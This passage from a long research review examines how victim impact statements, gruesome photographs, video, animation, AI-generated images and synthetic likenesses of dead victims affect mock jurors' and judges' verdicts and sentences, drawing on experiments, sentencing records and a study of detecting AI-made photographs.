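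Counting successes and failures in this way probably understates the effect. If a statement raised votes for death from 30 to 45 percent, an experiment with a hundred people would fail to detect the increase about two times in three. If statements had no effect, chance alone would produce about one positive result in 24 experiments, rather than the seven observed. Journals' preference for positive results could explain some of the excess, but probably not an effect as large as the one Paternoster and Deise found. The most reasonable reading is that some statements make some mock jurors considerably harsher, and that nobody can yet predict which statements will.

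### How far the results carry over to a courtroom

Many of the volunteers were students or paid online survey takers. That may matter less than it seems, since the largest effect came from the sample most like a real jury. A more serious weakness is that most researchers have used written statements, which leave out the speaker's voice, face and tears. If those carry much of the emotional force, as lawyers on both sides tend to assume, a written experiment will underestimate the effect in court. But it may also exaggerate the effect, because a one-page statement makes up a much larger share of a twenty-minute case summary than of a trial lasting weeks.

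The imaginary stakes matter too, since someone who ticks "death" on a questionnaire might hesitate with a defendant sitting a few yards away.

The experiments' focus on capital cases is the biggest problem with applying them to a video like the one Stacey Wales made. A choice between life and death is a crude measure of a statement's effect. A statement that made every juror slightly harsher might change few of those votes, but it could add months to a prison term, which may be why the experiments on other sentences found effects more often. Those experiments are more relevant to Horcasitas, but the review included only seven of them, and their volunteers acted as jurors, while a judge sentenced Horcasitas.

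Most of the experiments also compare a victim impact statement with no statement. At Horcasitas's sentencing, ten people spoke about Pelkey before the video was played, so the video might have added very little even if a first statement has a large effect.

### Statements that forgive

Pelkey's likeness voiced forgiveness for the man who killed him, but literature searches found no mock jury study in which a victim or relative forgives the defendant or asks for mercy. Any prediction of such a statement's effect has to come from research on anger and sympathy.

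If anger drives the harsher sentences, a forgiving statement should at least avoid the effect of an angry one, and it might calm people already angered by the crime. It should also weaken the wish to punish for the family's sake, because jurors who hear the family forgive the defendant have less reason to think a severe sentence would comfort them. Paternoster and Deise's volunteers rated, on an eleven-point scale, how much a death sentence would help the family, and each extra point raised the odds of a vote for death by 88 percent.

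On the other hand, forgiveness may make the victim's death seem a greater loss, as it may have done at Horcasitas's sentencing. *Sinners and Saints*, an experiment with 305 death-qualified people recruited online, gives some reason to doubt this, since it reports that the victim's social standing did not affect the sentence. But a juror could be unimpressed by a victim's standing and still be very moved by his generosity.

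Forgiveness seems more likely to shorten a sentence than to lengthen it. If so, the forgiving words probably did not lengthen Horcasitas's sentence, though the face and voice that delivered them might have. Researchers could test the effect of the words cheaply by filming a sister's statement twice, with and without a few forgiving lines, and asking viewers how angry they felt and how many years they would impose.

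## Experiments on photographs, video, animation and AI-made images

Most experiments on victim impact statements used written material, so they show little about what a face or a voice adds to the words. To find out, a researcher has to give two groups the same information in different forms. Psychologists have done this most often with photographs of injuries, where one group sees the wound and the other only reads a description, and less often with video and computer animation.

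### Gruesome words and gruesome pictures

Bright and Goodman-Delahunty (2006), in *Gruesome Evidence and Emotion*, varied the written descriptions and photographs in a murder case. Of the 102 Australian psychology students who took part, some read detailed descriptions of the victim's wounds and others read a plainer version. Within each group, some also saw gruesome photographs, some saw neutral ones, and some saw none.

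The photographs changed the students' emotions and verdicts, but the gruesome wording changed neither. *Grisly court evidence makes juries more likely to convict* (2007), a press release from the researchers' university, gives conviction rates of 41.2 percent with gruesome photographs, 38.2 percent with neutral ones and 8.8 percent with none. If the three groups were equal in size, 14, 13 and 3 people out of 34 voted to convict. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between gruesome photographs and none, but with groups this small the true effect could be anywhere from about 13 to 51 percentage points.

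The researchers traced part of the effect to anger. Students who saw gruesome photographs were angrier at the defendant than those who saw none, and they thought the prosecution's evidence came closer to justifying a guilty verdict, although everyone had the same evidence. A juror angered by the photographs votes to convict because the testimony looks stronger to her and she thinks the prosecution has proved its case, not because she knowingly sets the evidence aside.

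Photographs may influence jurors without their noticing. In 1997 Kevin Douglas and colleagues tested 120 Canadian students. Some saw photographs of a murder victim, either in color or in black and white, and the rest saw none. Those who saw the photographs were more likely to convict, but they rated their own fairness just as highly as the others did.

Anger can't explain all of the Australian result, however. Gruesome photographs made the prosecution's case look stronger than neutral ones did, but they led to only about one more conviction. Most of the increase in convictions occurred whether or not the photographs were gruesome. Perhaps a picture makes a crime feel more real, or a case with exhibits looks better prepared. This finding is more relevant to synthetic likenesses than the effect of gruesome photographs, because a likeness of a smiling man isn't gruesome either.

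An earlier experiment by the same researchers appears to contradict the finding about words, but it compared different crimes, so it doesn't test whether a more graphic account of the same crime makes jurors harsher. The researchers gave 68 students a written murder trial in which the killer either stabbed the victim in the chest or tortured her for over 30 minutes. The conviction rate was 34.4 percent for the torture and 13.9 percent for the stabbing. The difference is still troubling, since the torture was not evidence that the defendant was the killer.

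Australian judges had generally assumed that jurors could cope with graphic images. Justice Dunford admitted post-mortem photographs in 1998, reasoning that people who saw "blood and guts" on television week after week would not misuse the photographs. The students in these experiments had presumably seen similar things on television.

### Disgust, color and the rest of the evidence

In 2017 the psychologist Jessica Salerno published two experiments, with 193 and 354 people recruited online, that compared color photographs of a murder victim with black-and-white copies. The color versions increased disgust and convictions. According to CONCEPT Professional Training's *Disgust Reactions from Color Photographs Make Jurors More Conviction Prone*, both effects disappeared when the same photographs were in black and white. Jacobs, in *For Gruesome Crimes, Color Photos May Lead to Guilty Verdicts*,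 concluded that courts could show jurors the wounds without the color.

Salerno's larger experiment also varied the strength of the defense. Among people who only heard about the injuries, a strong defense led to fewer guilty votes than a weak one, as it should. Among those who also saw the photographs, the strength of the defense made much less difference. This is better evidence of unfair prejudice than a rise in convictions alone. A prosecutor can argue that convictions rose because the photographs were informative, but a picture of a wound contains no information about whether an unrelated defense argument is any good.

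Salerno and Phalen (2020), in *The Impact of Gruesome Photographs on Mock Jurors' Emotional Responses*, looked for the same process in a civil case. A guardrail had speared a driver's car and severed his leg, and he was suing the guardrail's manufacturer over its design. Both sides agreed about the injury. The 211 people in the analysis all read about it in the medical testimony, and some also saw a photograph of the severed leg. The photograph raised disgust by about half a point on a five-point scale. Each extra point of disgust was associated with about a third of a point more agreement, on a seven-point scale, with the driver's evidence unrelated to his injury, and about a fifth of a point less agreement with the company's unrelated evidence. People who favored the driver in this way were more likely to hold the company liable. The photograph had no effect on the damages participants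 awarded.

Only the photograph was randomly assigned, so the evidence for the later steps is weaker. Salerno and Phalen list the verdict first among the questions and the emotions last. If people answered in that order, some may have reported more disgust, or more faith in the driver's evidence, because they had just found in his favor.

In this experiment, the black-and-white photograph of the leg had much the same effect as the color one, so the promising remedy failed here too. Other studies of which features of the photographs matter have had mixed results. Bean (2020), in *The Effects of Differential Exposure to Gruesome Photographs on Mock Jurors' Emotions*, varied how long people saw a single photograph and when they saw it. Longer exposure led to more disgust, which was associated with harsher punishment, but verdicts did not change. In a second experiment, Bean held the viewing time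 constant and compared one photograph with four. Both versions increased guilty verdicts through disgust, neither increased punishment, and four photographs had no more effect than one. If that is right, a judge who cuts a set of photographs from four to one may do very little to reduce their effect on jurors.

### How large the effect is, and which emotion carries it

The Australian experiment probably exaggerates the typical effect. In 2018 Rebecca Grady and colleagues published a meta-analysis that pooled the available experiments to estimate an average effect. *Gore, gut feelings, and guilt* (van Doorn, Hoek and van Wingerden, 2025) reports that the meta-analysis found gruesome photographs increase guilty verdicts slightly compared with neutral photographs, and more compared with no photographs. Like the Australian results, these findings suggest that part of the effect comes from having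 a picture and part from what it shows.

Van Doorn and colleagues then reviewed nine experiments to see which emotion was responsible. Three of the six that tested disgust found that it accounted for some of the photographs' effect. Six of the eight that tested anger or a similar emotion found no such role for it. One of the two exceptions was the Australian experiment, where only anger at the defendant mattered. The reviewers concluded that disgust is the main emotion behind the effect, partly because the experiments supporting it were better. Salerno's two were the only ones of the nine with at least 50 people in each group. The reviewers' conclusion seems fair, though a small experiment that finds no role for anger is weak evidence that anger has none.

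The conclusion seems hard to reconcile with the research on victim impact statements, in which angry jurors were the ones who chose the death penalty. Van Doorn and colleagues suggest that anger is a wish to retaliate, which a sentence can satisfy much more directly than a finding of guilt. If so, anger may matter most at sentencing, where families are most likely to offer a likeness.

A video like Stacey Wales's, in which a bearded man in a green hat talks about forgiveness, is unlikely to disgust viewers. Disgust is the best-supported explanation of the photograph experiments, so that explanation doesn't apply to the Pelkey video, and lawyers should not cite those experiments as if they had measured the effect of a likeness. The experiments do show that a picture can change how people judge evidence it has no bearing on.

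### Moving images

Film generally moves people more than text. *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos*, a research article on reactions to innocent victims, cites experiments in which people reported stronger emotions after watching a video than after reading the same information. Moving pictures also produced stronger feelings than still ones, and greater changes in heart rate and skin conductance, a measure of sweating.

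The same article presents evidence that a more emotional depiction of suffering can make people disparage an innocent victim more. A common explanation is that people want to believe the world is fair, and finding fault with the victim protects that belief. Pelkey had got out and walked toward Horcasitas, which a viewer looking for fault could have held against him. A lifelike video could conceivably have hurt the family's cause with such a viewer, although a likeness that talks about friendship and forgiveness is very different from footage of someone in pain.

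Few experiments have tested crime footage on mock jurors. In one from 1991, Saul Kassin and David Garfield showed some volunteers a video of a crime scene. According to Salerno and Phalen's summary, the video aroused the volunteers' emotions and lowered their standard of proof, so they needed to be less sure of guilt to convict. In the photograph experiments, by contrast, the photographs made the prosecution's evidence seem stronger. Both effects hurt the defendant, but a judge who tells jurors to weigh the evidence calmly does not address the lower standard of proof.

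In a study of computer animation published in 1997, Kassin and Meghan Dunn asked mock jurors to decide whether a man who fell to his death from a building had slipped or jumped. The physical evidence was where his body landed, since a man who jumps should land farther from the wall than one who slips. When both sides used an animation that showed the fall neutrally, the mock jurors' decisions followed the physical evidence more closely. When each side's animation showed its own theory, decisions more often went against the physical evidence.

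This result bears on *Commonwealth v. Serge*, in which prosecutors used plain, silent figures to show the jury their theory of the shooting. Kassin and Dunn's experiment suggests that even plain figures can mislead jurors if the movements are one side's guess, because jurors may remember the movement and forget the measurement that contradicts it.

In 2006 Dunn, Peter Salovey and Neal Feigenson found that animations were more persuasive than static diagrams in a plane crash case but not in a car accident case. Most people can already picture two cars colliding, so an animation may add little. By the same reasoning, a likeness might matter most when the judge has no other way to picture the victim, but Judge Lang had already seen photographs of Pelkey in a slideshow.

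Real footage can mislead even when its content is unaltered. Eugene Caruso, Zachary Burns and Benjamin Converse showed people either surveillance video of a real murder or video of violent tackles in professional football, at normal speed or in slow motion. They reported in 2016 that slow motion made the action look more intentional, partly because viewers felt the person had had more time to act. This happened even when viewers knew how much time had really passed. Showing the video at both speeds reduced the effect but did not remove it.

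The difference between murder and manslaughter can depend on a second or two of thought, so jurors who misjudge how much time the defendant had may choose the wrong offense. But slow motion may be the only way to see which hand held the gun. A judge can let jurors watch the slow version for that purpose and require that they also see the event at full speed.

### Pictures that added little

Some pictures that lawyers expected to be powerful have had little effect. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*, a review of the experiments, includes studies in which expert testimony with brain images had no effect on verdicts or sentences. Scholars had worried for a time that scans of a defendant's brain would overly impress jurors.

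The review also separates studies that compared testimony with and without the images from studies that compared illustrated testimony with no testimony at all. Only the first kind can isolate the effect of the images. Someone who compared a sentencing that included the Pelkey video with one where nobody mentioned forgiveness would have the same problem as the second kind, and would attribute the effect of the script to the technology.

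In *The effect of different imaging techniques for the visualisation of evidence* (2019), Errickson, Fawcett and colleagues gave 91 mock jurors photographs of human remains, three-dimensional computer images or a printed model. The computer images and the model helped people follow the technical language, and verdicts did not differ significantly. With about 30 people in each group, only a large difference in verdicts would have been statistically significant. The gain in understanding is still a reason for courts to accept some computer-made exhibits, particularly where the alternative is a photograph of a body.

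### Telling real evidence from AI-made images

Whether people can recognize AI-made evidence is a separate question from how it affects them, and it matters for deepfakes rather than for synthetic likenesses, whose makers disclose what they are. For *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in everyday disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food, cracked screens and receipts. An AI model described each photograph, and six image generators used the descriptions to make 1,200 counterparts. Then 136 adults without forensic training each judged ten real and ten synthetic images, and four AI models judged all 1,400.

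People correctly identified images as real or synthetic 64.8 percent of the time, excluding the few images they marked as unsure. They mistook 34.6 percent of the synthetic images for real ones and 35.8 percent of the real images for synthetic ones. The results depended heavily on which generator had made the image.

| Image | Judged synthetic by people | Judged synthetic by the AI models, on average |
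|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 40.3% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 19.8% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 5.9% |
| Real photographs | 35.8% | 0% |

People called 48.5 percent of the best fakes synthetic, compared with 35.8 percent of real photographs. This suggests that they noticed some difference, though not nearly enough for a court to rely on. Tan and colleagues are therefore slightly too harsh when they describe people's performance on the two hardest generators as indistinguishable from chance.

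The AI models made the opposite error. They labeled no real photographs as synthetic, but they labeled most of the fakes from the four better generators as real. In this test, a "synthetic" label was therefore strong evidence that a photograph was fake, but a "real" label was very weak evidence that it was genuine. Even a "synthetic" label could be less reliable in court, because a model that made no mistakes on 200 real photographs could still mislabel up to about 1.5 percent of real photographs in general. If nearly all the photographs that reach a court are real, the model could wrongly flag more real photographs than it correctly flags fakes.

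People were right 82 percent of the time when they were most confident, and much less often when they felt unsure. Slower answers were less accurate, probably because people took longer on harder images. The fastest fifth of answers took about 12 seconds and were 72 percent correct, while the slowest fifth took about two minutes and were 60.6 percent correct.

Participants also judged 51.3 percent of the real receipts to be fake. They knew that some of the images might be AI-made, and half were, a far higher share than a judge is likely to see. But jurors who have heard a lot about deepfakes may be similarly suspicious, which would hurt an honest party with a genuine receipt.

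People and models tended to make different mistakes, so using both should catch more fakes than using either alone. Tan and colleagues recommend this, together with records of where a file came from. The figures will date quickly, since both the image generators and the models that judged the images have newer successors. The experiment used still pictures of objects, which people couldn't enlarge, and did not test faces, voices or video.

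Lang's remarks about the Pelkey video suggest that even perfect detection would not solve the problem of synthetic likenesses. The important question is whether viewers who know that a video is artificial still respond to it, or remember it, as though the person had spoken.

### An experiment with a synthetic likeness

None of the experiments above showed mock jurors or judges a synthetic likeness. The photograph studies used pictures of real injuries, the animations did not reproduce anyone's face, and Tan and colleagues asked people only whether an image was genuine. An experiment that tested synthetic likenesses on mock jurors or judges would be fairly simple and, with current software, cheap.

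The volunteers would read about a manslaughter like Pelkey's and learn the range of sentences available. Three groups would then hear the same two-minute script, in which the victim remembers his life and forgives the man who shot him. In the first group, the victim's sister would read the script and explain that it is what she believes her brother would have said. In the second, an actor whom the court introduces as an actor would play the brother. In the third, an AI likeness of the brother would speak, after a plain disclosure that the sister wrote the words. A fourth group would hear no statement, as a baseline.

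Comparing the likeness with the actor would reveal the most. Both speak as the victim, and viewers know that both are performances, but only the likeness has his face and voice. If the likeness led to different sentences, the resemblance would probably be the cause. A comparison of the sister with the actor is harder to interpret, because her grief is real and gives the court information about the harm. It still matters in practice, because a reading by the sister is the obvious substitute for the video.

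Volunteers should choose a sentence length in months before anyone asks about their feelings, so that the questions don't prompt them to dwell on the victim. They should then say, in their own words, what the victim thought of the defendant and how they know. Raters who don't know which version each volunteer saw could count how many answers credit the forgiveness to the victim and how many to the sister. The researchers should ask again a week later, because people often remember a message after forgetting who wrote it, and judges sometimes rule weeks after a hearing.

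The experiment would need to be larger than most of those on photographs. If the volunteers' sentences typically differ from the average by about two years, the researchers would need about 250 people in each group, or 1,000 in all, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a half-year difference between two versions. They should also use several victims, sisters and actors. With only one of each, a wooden likeness or an unusually gifted actor could determine the result.

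The results could support one of the two objections to likenesses and weaken the other. If the likeness led to the same prison sentences as the sister's reading, but many more people said that the victim had forgiven the defendant, that would weaken the objection about emotional force and strengthen the one about attribution. The opposite could happen if viewers remembered that the sister wrote the words but were so moved by her brother's face that they added a year to the sentence.

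A living volunteer could play the victim and consent to the likeness, so the researchers would not need to use a dead man's. He could also record the script himself. The researchers could then compare the AI version with real footage of him saying the same words, which a court could not do for a victim who has died.

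## Sentencing records and experiments with judges

Because mock jurors' sentences are hypothetical, researchers have also used prison records and followed court cases to test whether victim impact statements lengthen real sentences. Most have found little or no effect. Other researchers have run experiments on judges, who impose most American sentences. Judges often find it harder than the law presumes to ignore material they should not have seen.

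### Sentences before and after the victims' rights laws

American states gave victims the right to be heard at different times. The right first entered a state constitution in 1982, and by 2000 all fifty states allowed victim impact evidence. If victim impact statements lengthen sentences, the increase should appear in some states years before it appears in others. Kahhale, Hackel and Zaki (2025), in *Balancing Emotional Scales*, looked for this pattern in 918,152 prison records from 21 states, collected by the U.S. Bureau of Justice Statistics between 1983 and 2009. Each record concerned someone in prison for a single offense: robbery (462,223 records), assault (389,768) or rape (66,161). The researchers compared sentences from before and after each state's law, adjusting for the state, the year, and the prisoner's age, gender, race, ethnicity and number of crimes.

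They found no statistically significant change for any of the three crimes. After the laws, robbery sentences were about 2 percent longer, but allowing for chance, the true change could be anywhere from a fall of 0.4 percent to a rise of 4.4 percent. Rape sentences were 2.6 percent shorter, with a range from a fall of 7 percent to a rise of 2 percent. The estimate for assault, a fall of nearly 8 percent, is far less precise than I would expect from 389,768 records, so the article may contain a misplaced decimal point.

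A result like this can mean that the laws changed nothing or that the data are too noisy to reveal a change. Kahhale and colleagues therefore calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model predicts the data than another. For all three crimes, the data were more likely under the model that left out the laws, by a factor of about 76 for robbery, 88 for rape and 250 for assault. Researchers usually call anything above 10 strong evidence. But a Bayes factor depends on which effect sizes are likely under the rival model, so these ratios are much stronger evidence against a big jump in sentences than against a rise of 1 or 2 percent.

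### What a law's start date leaves out

Kahhale and colleagues acknowledge that the records do not show whether anyone made a victim impact statement in a particular case. Suppose that after the law changed, victims made statements in one in five robbery cases, and each statement added 10 percent to the sentence. The average robbery sentence would rise by only 2 percent. The researchers estimated a rise of that size and could not distinguish it from zero. Yet in a case where the victim made a statement, a five-year sentence would become six months longer. Some victims had presumably also communicated with the judge before the law changed, through the prosecutor or a letter, which would further reduce the difference between the two periods.

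The records also include only people who went to prison. If a statement leads a judge to choose prison over probation, it adds someone to the records, probably with a short sentence. That lowers the average sentence and could hide an increase for people who would have gone to prison anyway.

Each state introduced its law only once, so the 918,152 records contain just 21 such changes. Many states were also rewriting their sentencing laws in the same decades, so the true uncertainty is greater than the ranges above suggest. The researchers left out murder and manslaughter, the crimes for which a family might want a likeness of the dead.

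The study is still strong evidence against the most alarming predictions. If ordinary victims routinely affected judges as strongly as the police officer's sister affected Paternoster and Deise's mock jurors, sentences would have risen sharply as states began letting victims speak, and a rise that large would be hard to miss in these records.

### The victim's statement and the defendant's

Kahhale and colleagues suspected that the laws changed little because people sympathize with victims whether or not they hear from them. They tested this in two online experiments, with 183 volunteers in 2018 and 233 in 2019, after excluding about a quarter of the people they recruited, mostly for failing questions about the facts. Everyone read a police report of a car burglary and assault and learned that the defendant was guilty. Some then read a statement from the victim describing his terror and the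 anxiety he felt for weeks afterward, some read one from the defendant explaining himself and expressing remorse, and others read both or neither. Everyone then chose a prison sentence.

| Statements read | Average sentence in years, 2018 | Average sentence in years, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.18 | 4.53 |
| Victim's only | 6.27 | 3.95 |
| Defendant's only | 2.36 | 2.52 |
| Both | 3.22 | 2.96 |

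The average effect of the victim's statement is the average sentence in the two groups that read it minus the average in the two that did not. For 2018 that is (6.27 + 3.22)/2 − (4.18 + 2.36)/2, an increase of about 1.5 years. The same calculation for the defendant's statement is (2.36 + 3.22)/2 − (4.18 + 6.27)/2, a decrease of about 2.4 years. In 2019 the victim's statement shortened the average sentence by less than a month, and the defendant's shortened it by 1.5 years.

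Part of the increase in 2018 also came from one person who read only the victim's statement and chose 40 years. Without that answer, the group's average falls from 6.27 years to about 5.6.

The researchers tested which statement mattered more by subtracting one effect from the other. This test is weaker than it looks, because the effects in 2018 had opposite signs, so two equally powerful statements would also have produced a large difference. A better test is to compare the people who read both statements with the people who read neither, since equally powerful statements would cancel out and the two groups would choose the same average sentence. The people who read both chose sentences about a year shorter in 2018 and 1.6 years shorter in 2019. Chance could easily explain the 2018 gap but probably not the 2019 gap, and together they support the researchers' conclusion that the defendant's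 statement had more influence.

Kahhale and colleagues attribute this to what they call an empathic default. In 2018, volunteers who had read only the police report felt nearly as much empathy for the victim as those who had also read the victim's statement. They rated the defendant 72 percent human on a scale of how "evolved" he seemed, compared with 92 percent among those who had read the defendant's statement alone. In 2019, people who read the defendant's statement felt less outrage, blamed his circumstances more and his character less, and thought him less likely to offend again. The researchers found evidence in 2018 that seeing him as more human partly explained the shorter sentences, but that finding did not hold up in 2019.

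A simpler explanation is that the defendant's statement gave the volunteers more new information than the victim's did, some of it relevant to whether the defendant would offend again. Anyone can guess that an assault is frightening, but a police report rarely shows whether the attacker is sorry. The experiments cannot separate this explanation from empathy because they used only one statement from each man, and the defendant's was remorseful. A defiant statement might well have lengthened the sentence.

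If new information is what influences a sentence, a victim's forgiveness should have more effect than a victim's distress, because few people would assume forgiveness. That makes it more important to identify whose words the court is hearing in a case like Pelkey's, where his sister wrote the script that expressed forgiveness.

### Older studies of real cases

Kahhale and colleagues found only six earlier studies of court records, most of them small or limited to death penalty cases or yes-or-no decisions. In one of them, published in 1990, Edna Erez and Pamela Tontodonato examined about 500 felony cases that Ohio courts handled between 1985 and 1988. When the victim had filed a written impact statement, the offender was more likely to go to prison than to receive probation, even after the researchers adjusted for the offense and the offender's record, but the prison terms were not longer.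 The statements may not have caused the difference, though, because the victims who filed them may have suffered more. The 918,152 prison records could not reveal an effect on whether offenders go to prison.

In 1994, Robert Davis and Barbara Smith reported a field experiment on victim impact statements in the Bronx. They randomly divided 293 victims of robbery, assault and burglary into three groups. They interviewed one group and sent the court a written impact statement for each victim, interviewed the second without producing statements, and did neither for the third. The statements did not lead to harsher sentences or make sentences match the harm to the victim more closely. Davis and Smith suggested that court officials habitually based sentences on the charge and the defendant's record, and made little use of anything else.

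This is the best evidence from a real court, because only chance determined which cases had a statement. Its main limitation is that the statements were documents in a file, which a busy judge can skim or leave unread. It is much harder to ignore a weeping sister or a video on a courtroom screen. With fewer than 300 cases, Davis and Smith could also have missed a modest effect.

In 2003, Theodore Eisenberg, Stephen Garvey and Martin Wells published an analysis of interviews with more than 200 people who had served on capital juries in South Carolina. Prosecutors there had used victim impact evidence much more often after the Supreme Court allowed it in *Payne*, and jurors who heard it tended to admire the victim more. But the researchers found no significant link between death sentences and either the evidence or admiration for the victim. This fits the idea that a statement can make a victim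 more vivid without changing the punishment. These findings are weaker than the number of interviews suggests, though, because several jurors often came from the same trial, and each trial had only one outcome.

### Why the courtroom results may differ

Prosecutors decide when to call the victim's family, and they may do so most often when they fear the jury will spare the defendant. Victim impact evidence could then raise the chance of a death sentence in every case where jurors hear it and still show no overall link with death sentences. This could explain the South Carolina result but not the Bronx one, because the Bronx researchers assigned the statements at random.

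In real hearings, defendants can also normally address the court before the judge passes sentence, and a defense lawyer argues for leniency. Most experiments on victim impact statements give the defendant little chance to speak. Kahhale and colleagues' volunteers chose much shorter sentences after reading even a brief statement from the defendant. A victim's statement that has a large effect on its own may matter much less when the defense replies.

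Plea bargains also limit the effect. Most American convictions come from guilty pleas, and the lawyers have often agreed on a sentence or a narrow range before the victim speaks. A judge moved by the victim's statement may then have as little room to raise the sentence as Judge Lang had at Horcasitas's hearing.

The most important difference may be that court records cover ordinary statements, many of them short and written, while experimenters often choose powerful ones. The courtroom studies are good evidence that the average statement adds little to the average prison term. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of an unusually powerful exhibit, which is what a family hopes to create when it commissions a likeness.

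### Can judges ignore what they should not have seen?

American law generally presumes that judges can ignore inadmissible evidence. The Supreme Court wrote in 1981 that judges "routinely hear inadmissible evidence that they are presumed to ignore". Arizona's highest court had applied the same presumption in 1964. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, tested the presumption on 265 judges at five training conferences. Of those judges, 105 came from Maricopa County, where Lang would later sentence Horcasitas.

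The judges read short written cases and ruled on them. For each case, some judges also received information that they legally had to disregard. In most scenarios, these judges first had to rule on whether they could use it. The table compares judges who never saw the information with those who saw it and either excluded it or were instructed not to use it. In the search case, the judges who had not seen the information were deciding whether to grant a warrant.

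| Information to disregard | Decision | Had not seen it | Had seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's $175,000 settlement demand | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Plaintiff's $10 million settlement demand | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Plaintiff's private talk with his lawyer | Ruled for the plaintiff | 55.6% | 29.2% |
| Sexual history of an alleged rape victim | Convicted the defendant | 49.1% | 20.0% |
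| Plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts the prosecution had promised not to use | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| Drugs and a gun found in a car search | Found good grounds for the search | 23.9% | 27.7% |
| Confession after police refused to call a lawyer | Convicted the defendant | 17.7% | 20.7% |

The differences in the first six rows are too large to be due to chance, except for the old fraud convictions, where the evidence is borderline. The judges who excluded the information were probably those who thought it least important, so the comparison may understate its influence. Some judges foresaw the problem, including one who added a box labeled "recuse self" to the questionnaire and ticked it.

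The case closest to Horcasitas's involved the sentencing of a man convicted of possessing 150 grams of methamphetamine. He faced 78 to 97 months under the federal guidelines. He had agreed to cooperate, and prosecutors had promised not to use what he told them against him. He then revealed that he had helped his cousin make the drug and that the cousin's 15-year-old girlfriend often tested it for them. The prosecutors broke their promise and asked for a much longer sentence.

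Thirteen of the fifteen federal judges who read this refused the request, as the law required, but seven of those thirteen gave the man more than 78 months. Among the judges who had not heard about the girl, twelve gave exactly 78 months and one gave 60, a sentence Wistrich and colleagues left out of the comparison. On average, the judges who ruled correctly still added about eight months.

The groups were tiny, and the analogy with a synthetic likeness is imperfect. The judges had good reason to believe the story about the girl, and it made the crime look much worse. A judge who excludes a likeness because its speech is invented has a reason to doubt that speech. But the experiment shows that correctly excluding material on the record does not guarantee that it had no effect.

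The judges did much better with the search and the confession. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges may have developed rules of thumb for deciding whether the police had good enough grounds for a search, and the rule about confessions is equally familiar. If practice is the reason, these results give little reassurance about AI-generated likenesses, because almost no judge has practice at disregarding a speech delivered by a lifelike recreation of a dead man. The groups were also so small that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. If knowing the result of the search had raised approvals by 20 percentage points, the experiment would have had only a 56.5 percent chance of detecting the increase, even at borderline statistical significance. In later work, the same researchers found that judges had more trouble disregarding an improperly obtained confession when the crime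 was murder than when it was robbery.

Judges may not be much better than other people at ignoring information that the law tells them to disregard. In an experiment, Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos told judges and members of the public about safety measures that a defendant had taken after an accident. The law required them to ignore this information, but it affected both groups, and to a similar degree.

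### Sympathy and legal rulings

A judge has to decide whether a video is proper before deciding how much weight to give it. In *Heart Versus Head*, Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015) tested whether sympathy for one side affects legal rulings of this kind. In six experiments with about 1,800 judges, mostly American and a few Canadian, they kept the legal question the same and changed the person it concerned.

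In the largest experiment, 508 judges read about a Peruvian man who had pasted a forged visa into his genuine passport, and decided whether this counted as forging an identification document. In one version, the man wanted to earn money for his nine-year-old daughter's liver transplant. In the other, a drug cartel had hired him to hunt down someone who had stolen from it. The man's motive had no bearing on the legal question, but 44 percent of the judges who read about the father ruled against him, compared with 60 percent of those who read about the man hired by the cartel.

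The federal judges in this experiment also chose a sentence, and in doing so they could properly consider the father's motives. They could have shown him mercy through the sentence alone, but their sympathy seems to have affected their reading of the law as well.

Other experiments gave similar results. In one, judges considered a marijuana charge against a defendant who had obtained a doctor's support for using the drug only after his arrest. When he was a 55-year-old dying of cancer, 84 percent dismissed the charge, compared with 54 percent when he was an unemployed 19-year-old with mild seizures who was on probation for beating his ex-girlfriend. Among bankruptcy judges, 52 percent canceled a credit card debt that the debtor had run up while caring for a sick mother, but only 32 percent did so when the money had paid for a spring break trip. The bankruptcy result is less clear because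 the debtor who cared for a sick mother may have seemed more honest, which could be legally relevant.

In a drug-testing case, 44 percent of judges admitted the evidence when the test had found marijuana and 55 percent when it had found heroin, although the type of drug had no bearing on whether the test was lawful. The difference was of borderline statistical significance. State judges also awarded higher punitive damages against out-of-state polluters than against in-state ones, a median of $1.5 million versus $1 million.

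Another experiment suggests a possible remedy. Minnesota judges had to decide whether a city could strip-search everyone it put in jail. When the plaintiff was a student arrested at a tuition protest, 84 percent ruled for her, compared with 50 percent for a violent robber who brought the same challenge. When each plaintiff sued on behalf of everyone in the same position, the figures were 65 and 51 percent. Reminding judges of the other people their ruling would affect seems to have weakened their sympathy for the student, though the evidence is borderline. A judge deciding whether to watch an AI likeness offered by a family could similarly ask whether the same rule would admit a defendant's AI video of his dead mother pleading for mercy.

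Some results did not match the researchers' expectations. When they gave a version of the strip-search case to Ohio appellate judges, 63 percent sided with the robber and 48 percent with a nun arrested at an antiwar protest, a difference that could be due to chance. Canadian judges who specialized in criminal trials treated the two marijuana defendants almost identically.

Wistrich and colleagues also chose close legal questions and very different litigants, so sympathy probably has less influence in an ordinary case with clear law. Even in the visa case, the 16-point gap suggests that most judges would have ruled the same way for either man. But the legality of synthetic likenesses is still unsettled in most American courts, and grieving families will often be the ones asking to show them. These are the kinds of conditions in which sympathy could most easily influence the judges' rulings.

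In *Why Choose?*, Maroney accepts that these experiments offer strong evidence that liking or disliking someone can sway a legal ruling. But she objects that the choice between heart and head is false, and that the experiments do not address judicial emotion more broadly. So the findings do not imply that a judge should feel nothing at a sentencing. Sympathy becomes a problem when it affects a question it has no bearing on, such as whether a dead man really said something.

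### A war crimes appeal and the judges' reasons

Most of these experiments used cases about a page long. In 2016 Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published a more realistic test with about thirty U.S. federal judges. Each had roughly an hour to read legal papers and decide an appeal by a man convicted of war crimes in the Balkans. The researchers varied whether an earlier case supported or weakened the conviction, and whether the man seemed hateful or showed regret for the bloodshed.

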